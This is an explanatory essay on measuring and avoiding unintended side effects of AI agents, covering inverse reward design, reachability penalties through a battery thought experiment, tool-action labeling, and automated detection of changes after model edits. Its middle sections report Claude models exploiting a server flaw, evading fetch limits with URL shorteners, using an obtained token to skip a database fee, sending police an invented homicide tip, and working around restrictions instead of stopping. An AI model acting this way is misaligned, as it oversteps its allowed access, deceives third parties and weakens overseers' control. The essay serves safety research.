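Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses no baseline and no deviation measure. The agent treats the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. If $r$ is a candidate for the true reward and $\tilde r$ is the proxy the designer wrote, the agent assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\, V_r(\pi_{\tilde r})\big),$$

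where $V_r(\pi_{\tilde r})$ is the true reward earned in the training environment by a policy that optimizes the proxy, and $\kappa$ reflects how reliably designers choose good proxies. Designers are therefore likelier to write proxies that lead to good behavior in training. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate reward, and the agent can then choose actions that do reasonably well under all the plausible ones.

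The 400 MWh battery shows where this helps. Suppose its designers wrote a revenue objective and tested it only on days with the midday price gap, when a cycle earns $9,788. Any wear cost below $9,788 per cycle leads to the same dispatch on those days, so the tests can't distinguish a wear cost of zero from one of $5,000. A night cycle worth $941 is profitable under a candidate reward with no wear cost but loses money under one with a $5,000 wear cost, so a cautious controller leaves the battery idle when that cycle becomes available.

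If the test days had included the night cycle and the designers had kept the revenue objective anyway, the controller would estimate that wear probably costs less than $941. Krakovna and colleagues identify this as the method's main limit. It assumes the objective is right for the training environment, so it can't correct one that was wrong there. Someone must also have thought of wear, because the candidate rewards have to include it as a possible term.

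### A thought experiment with the battery

Battery engineers could identify degradation themselves, so they didn't need a general measure of side effects. The battery is therefore a useful test of whether relative reachability would have penalized degradation if nobody had listed it. The following analysis is an original thought experiment, not a published test. It uses the stepwise baseline without discounting, leaves out the simulated futures at first, and assumes the earlier rate of 0.0067% of capacity lost per full cycle.

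In the bucket model, a state is just an amount of stored energy. The battery can return to any amount by charging or discharging, so no action makes a state unreachable. The penalty is therefore zero whatever its weight, and the controller runs the night cycle as before.

Now suppose the model also tracks capacity, in small equal steps from 100% down to retirement at 80%, with the same number of charge levels at each step. Lost capacity never comes back, so a battery at 90% can reach only half of the states. A full cycle uses up 0.0067 of the 20 percentage points and closes off about 1/3,000 of the states. The penalty is

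$$\beta\,\frac{Q}{Q_{\text{EOL}}},$$

where $Q$ is the capacity lost beyond what resting would have cost and $Q_{\text{EOL}}$ is the 20 points available. This is the ordinary degradation penalty, with a price of $\beta / Q_{\text{EOL}}$ per point. Relative reachability would therefore have produced the right kind of penalty without anyone naming wear as a cost, but only after someone had included battery health in the model.

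The measurement also has to be fine enough. If the model tracked capacity in steps of 1%, it would register no change for about 149 cycles, so a controller planning two days ahead would almost never incur a penalty. Usable capacity alone would also be a poor measurement for the German home batteries whose software hid part of the aging.

Someone must still choose the weight $\beta$. The battery will skip the night cycle and keep the midday one only if $\beta$ is between about $2.8 million and $29.4 million. If the owner sets $\beta$ to the battery's purchase cost, the penalty equals the depreciation price. At the $200 per kWh that He and colleagues assumed, this battery would cost $80 million, the penalty would be about $26,700 per cycle, and the battery would never run. The reachability formula contains no information about electricity prices, so it can't be used to choose a better value.

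#### Resting as a baseline

Calendar aging makes the baseline harder to choose, because a resting battery also loses capacity. The stepwise baseline by definition assigns no penalty to resting, even though a battery that sits full for a week loses about as much capacity as it would in ten cycles. Most of the recorded South Korean fires also broke out in full, idle systems.

Simulating the idle futures, as Krakovna and colleagues do for delayed harm, would penalize the controller for charging, since a full battery ages faster than an empty one. But the battery stays full in the simulation, when the controller actually plans to sell the energy that evening. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for filling the battery would cover up to 99 hours of aging at full charge, equal to about six cycles. At a weight of $10 million, the penalty on the midday cycle could rise from about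 $3,300 to $24,000, which would leave the battery idle.

The full inaction baseline compares the working battery with one that has sat idle since delivery. If it was delivered fully charged, the idle battery loses about 3.7% of its capacity in a year. Cycling once a day takes away about 2.4%, so the working battery could lose another 1.2 points to calendar aging and still be in better condition than the idle one. The controller would then receive no penalty for wear. If the penalty also counted improvements, the controller would be penalized for keeping the battery in better condition than the idle one. It could reduce that penalty by wearing the battery out, just as an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt could reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

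The starting state looks more promising here than in the sushi restaurant. It would make the controller pay for all lost capacity, including calendar aging, so the controller would have a reason to rest at low charge. In the restaurant, slowing a natural change meant taking a customer's meal, but a battery owner wants the controller to slow aging. A designer has to know who benefits from a change before choosing the baseline that resists it. (This baseline also charges for the same lost capacity again at every later step, so the weight would need to be much smaller.)

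A better baseline might be a battery that discharges to a low level and then rests, just as following the road is a better baseline for a car. But an engineer would choose that battery baseline only after learning that batteries age faster when full.

The future-task penalty comes closest to solving the pricing problem. Let the future tasks be the remaining days of trading, and let $V$ be the revenue the battery can still earn. The penalty is then the future revenue lost by cycling today instead of resting. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and counts gains as well as losses, the controller solves the same problem as Xu's dynamic program and needs the same forecast of prices years ahead. To use this penalty, a household robot would need a list of everything its owner might ask for later, with a value for each request.

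### Unlisted side effects on real websites

Current AI agents act in settings much more like the robot's room than the battery. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

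One case shows how a list of forbidden actions can fail. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

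Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28, during a review of past runs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic's report leaves out how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it reviewed and how often the behaviors occurred. The cases therefore show that these behaviors can occur, but they can't be used to estimate how frequent they are.

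An impact measure might have penalized the false tip, since nobody can unsend a message. But the agent's model of the world would have to include the police department's records. If it included only the web page, submitting the form would look reversible, because the agent could reload the page. A battery model that omits capacity has the same gap. A reachability penalty would also apply to legitimate submissions, such as a hotel booking, so the designer would still need a weight that separated these from false tips.

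Other side effects would be harder to catch by measuring reachability. Bot Mutiny describes a research project in which Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Copying data leaves the database unchanged, so the action closes off hardly any states. The agency lost revenue and control over access, and reachability measures neither.

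Knowing that an action could do harm is also not enough. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript so that Claude Mythos 5 had stronger signs that its actions were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. The cost was in the model's reasoning but had too little influence on what it did, much as the bucket model in the battery experiment predicted a loss of capacity that its objective ignored. (Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.)

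Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training and has built monitoring tools that, in its tests, blocked every described case. Those tests covered only side effects that Anthropic had already found, so they give little evidence about whether the tools would block a new one. The company has also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools work reliably. This prevents unlisted side effects on outside websites, but it also rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

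### Labeling the actions instead

A designer who can't list every consequence may still be able to label which actions are hard to reverse. For *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office called EffectWorld, where an AI agent manages email, a calendar and tasks by calling software tools. Each tool has one of four labels, and each label comes with a rule.

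| Label | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Find calendar events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move an event | Read the current version first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

The labels depend on each action's consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't take it back once the recipients have read it. A program replays the agent's calls and checks them against the rules, so no person or second AI model has to judge the outcome.

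Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks, despite instructions to confirm irreversible actions. It asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. It also changed something unrelated to the request in 10% of tasks. After Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on examples of correct behavior, it completed over 99% of the same kinds of task without breaking any of the safety rules. On a harder set that included unfamiliar requests, violations fell from 0.15 per task to 0.003.

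The confirmation behavior transferred only partly to an online shop with tools that were not in the model's training. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the trained model's confirmation requests were tied to the names of the office tools. In a separate training run, they wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed some of the tools, but this improved confirmation in the shop only a little. The model had learned which actions needed permission better than it had learned the general rule.

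Labels also work best when each tool does one thing. An agent with a web browser might use one tool both to submit a search and to send a tip to the police. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does to the outside world.

Their approach has the same goal as a reachability penalty, but it replaces the calculation with a human judgment about each tool. They write that researchers have mostly studied the unwanted side effects of language-model agents in evaluations. Some have built guards outside the model, including one that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

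### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Developers can also cause side effects when they modify a model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds these side effects without a list of what to look for.

The method gives the original and modified models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to guess which model wrote each of a set of new answers. The method keeps a hypothesis only if it helps significantly, after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. Generating and testing each hypothesis costs about nine cents.

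Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or interest. The method identified the persona in every run, using only prompts about other topics. They then applied it to three real modifications.

In one of these, the researchers changed ten facts stored in a Llama 3 model, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in the model's attitudes. The new method showed that the edited model often brought up politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A developer who checked only the ten facts and ran only the standard test would have missed both changes.

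Another modification was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. The method found no differences on prompts about values and personality, but it confirmed an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses on prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements about people and other subjects. These hypotheses were mostly about vaguer or less accurate answers. The differences were mild, and the method found them only because the researchers had included that type of prompt.

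The third case compared a Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. Besides reasoning step by step, the new version refused harmful requests more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight. These side effects were welcome, but a penalty on every change in behavior would have discouraged them.

Once the method has found a change, a developer can measure it and add it to the training objective, as battery engineers did with calendar aging. But Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and can miss unusual ones. A laboratory test of typical cells is poorly suited to finding rare failures for the same reason. The method also compares single replies, so in its current form it would not detect an agent that submits a false police tip several steps into a task.
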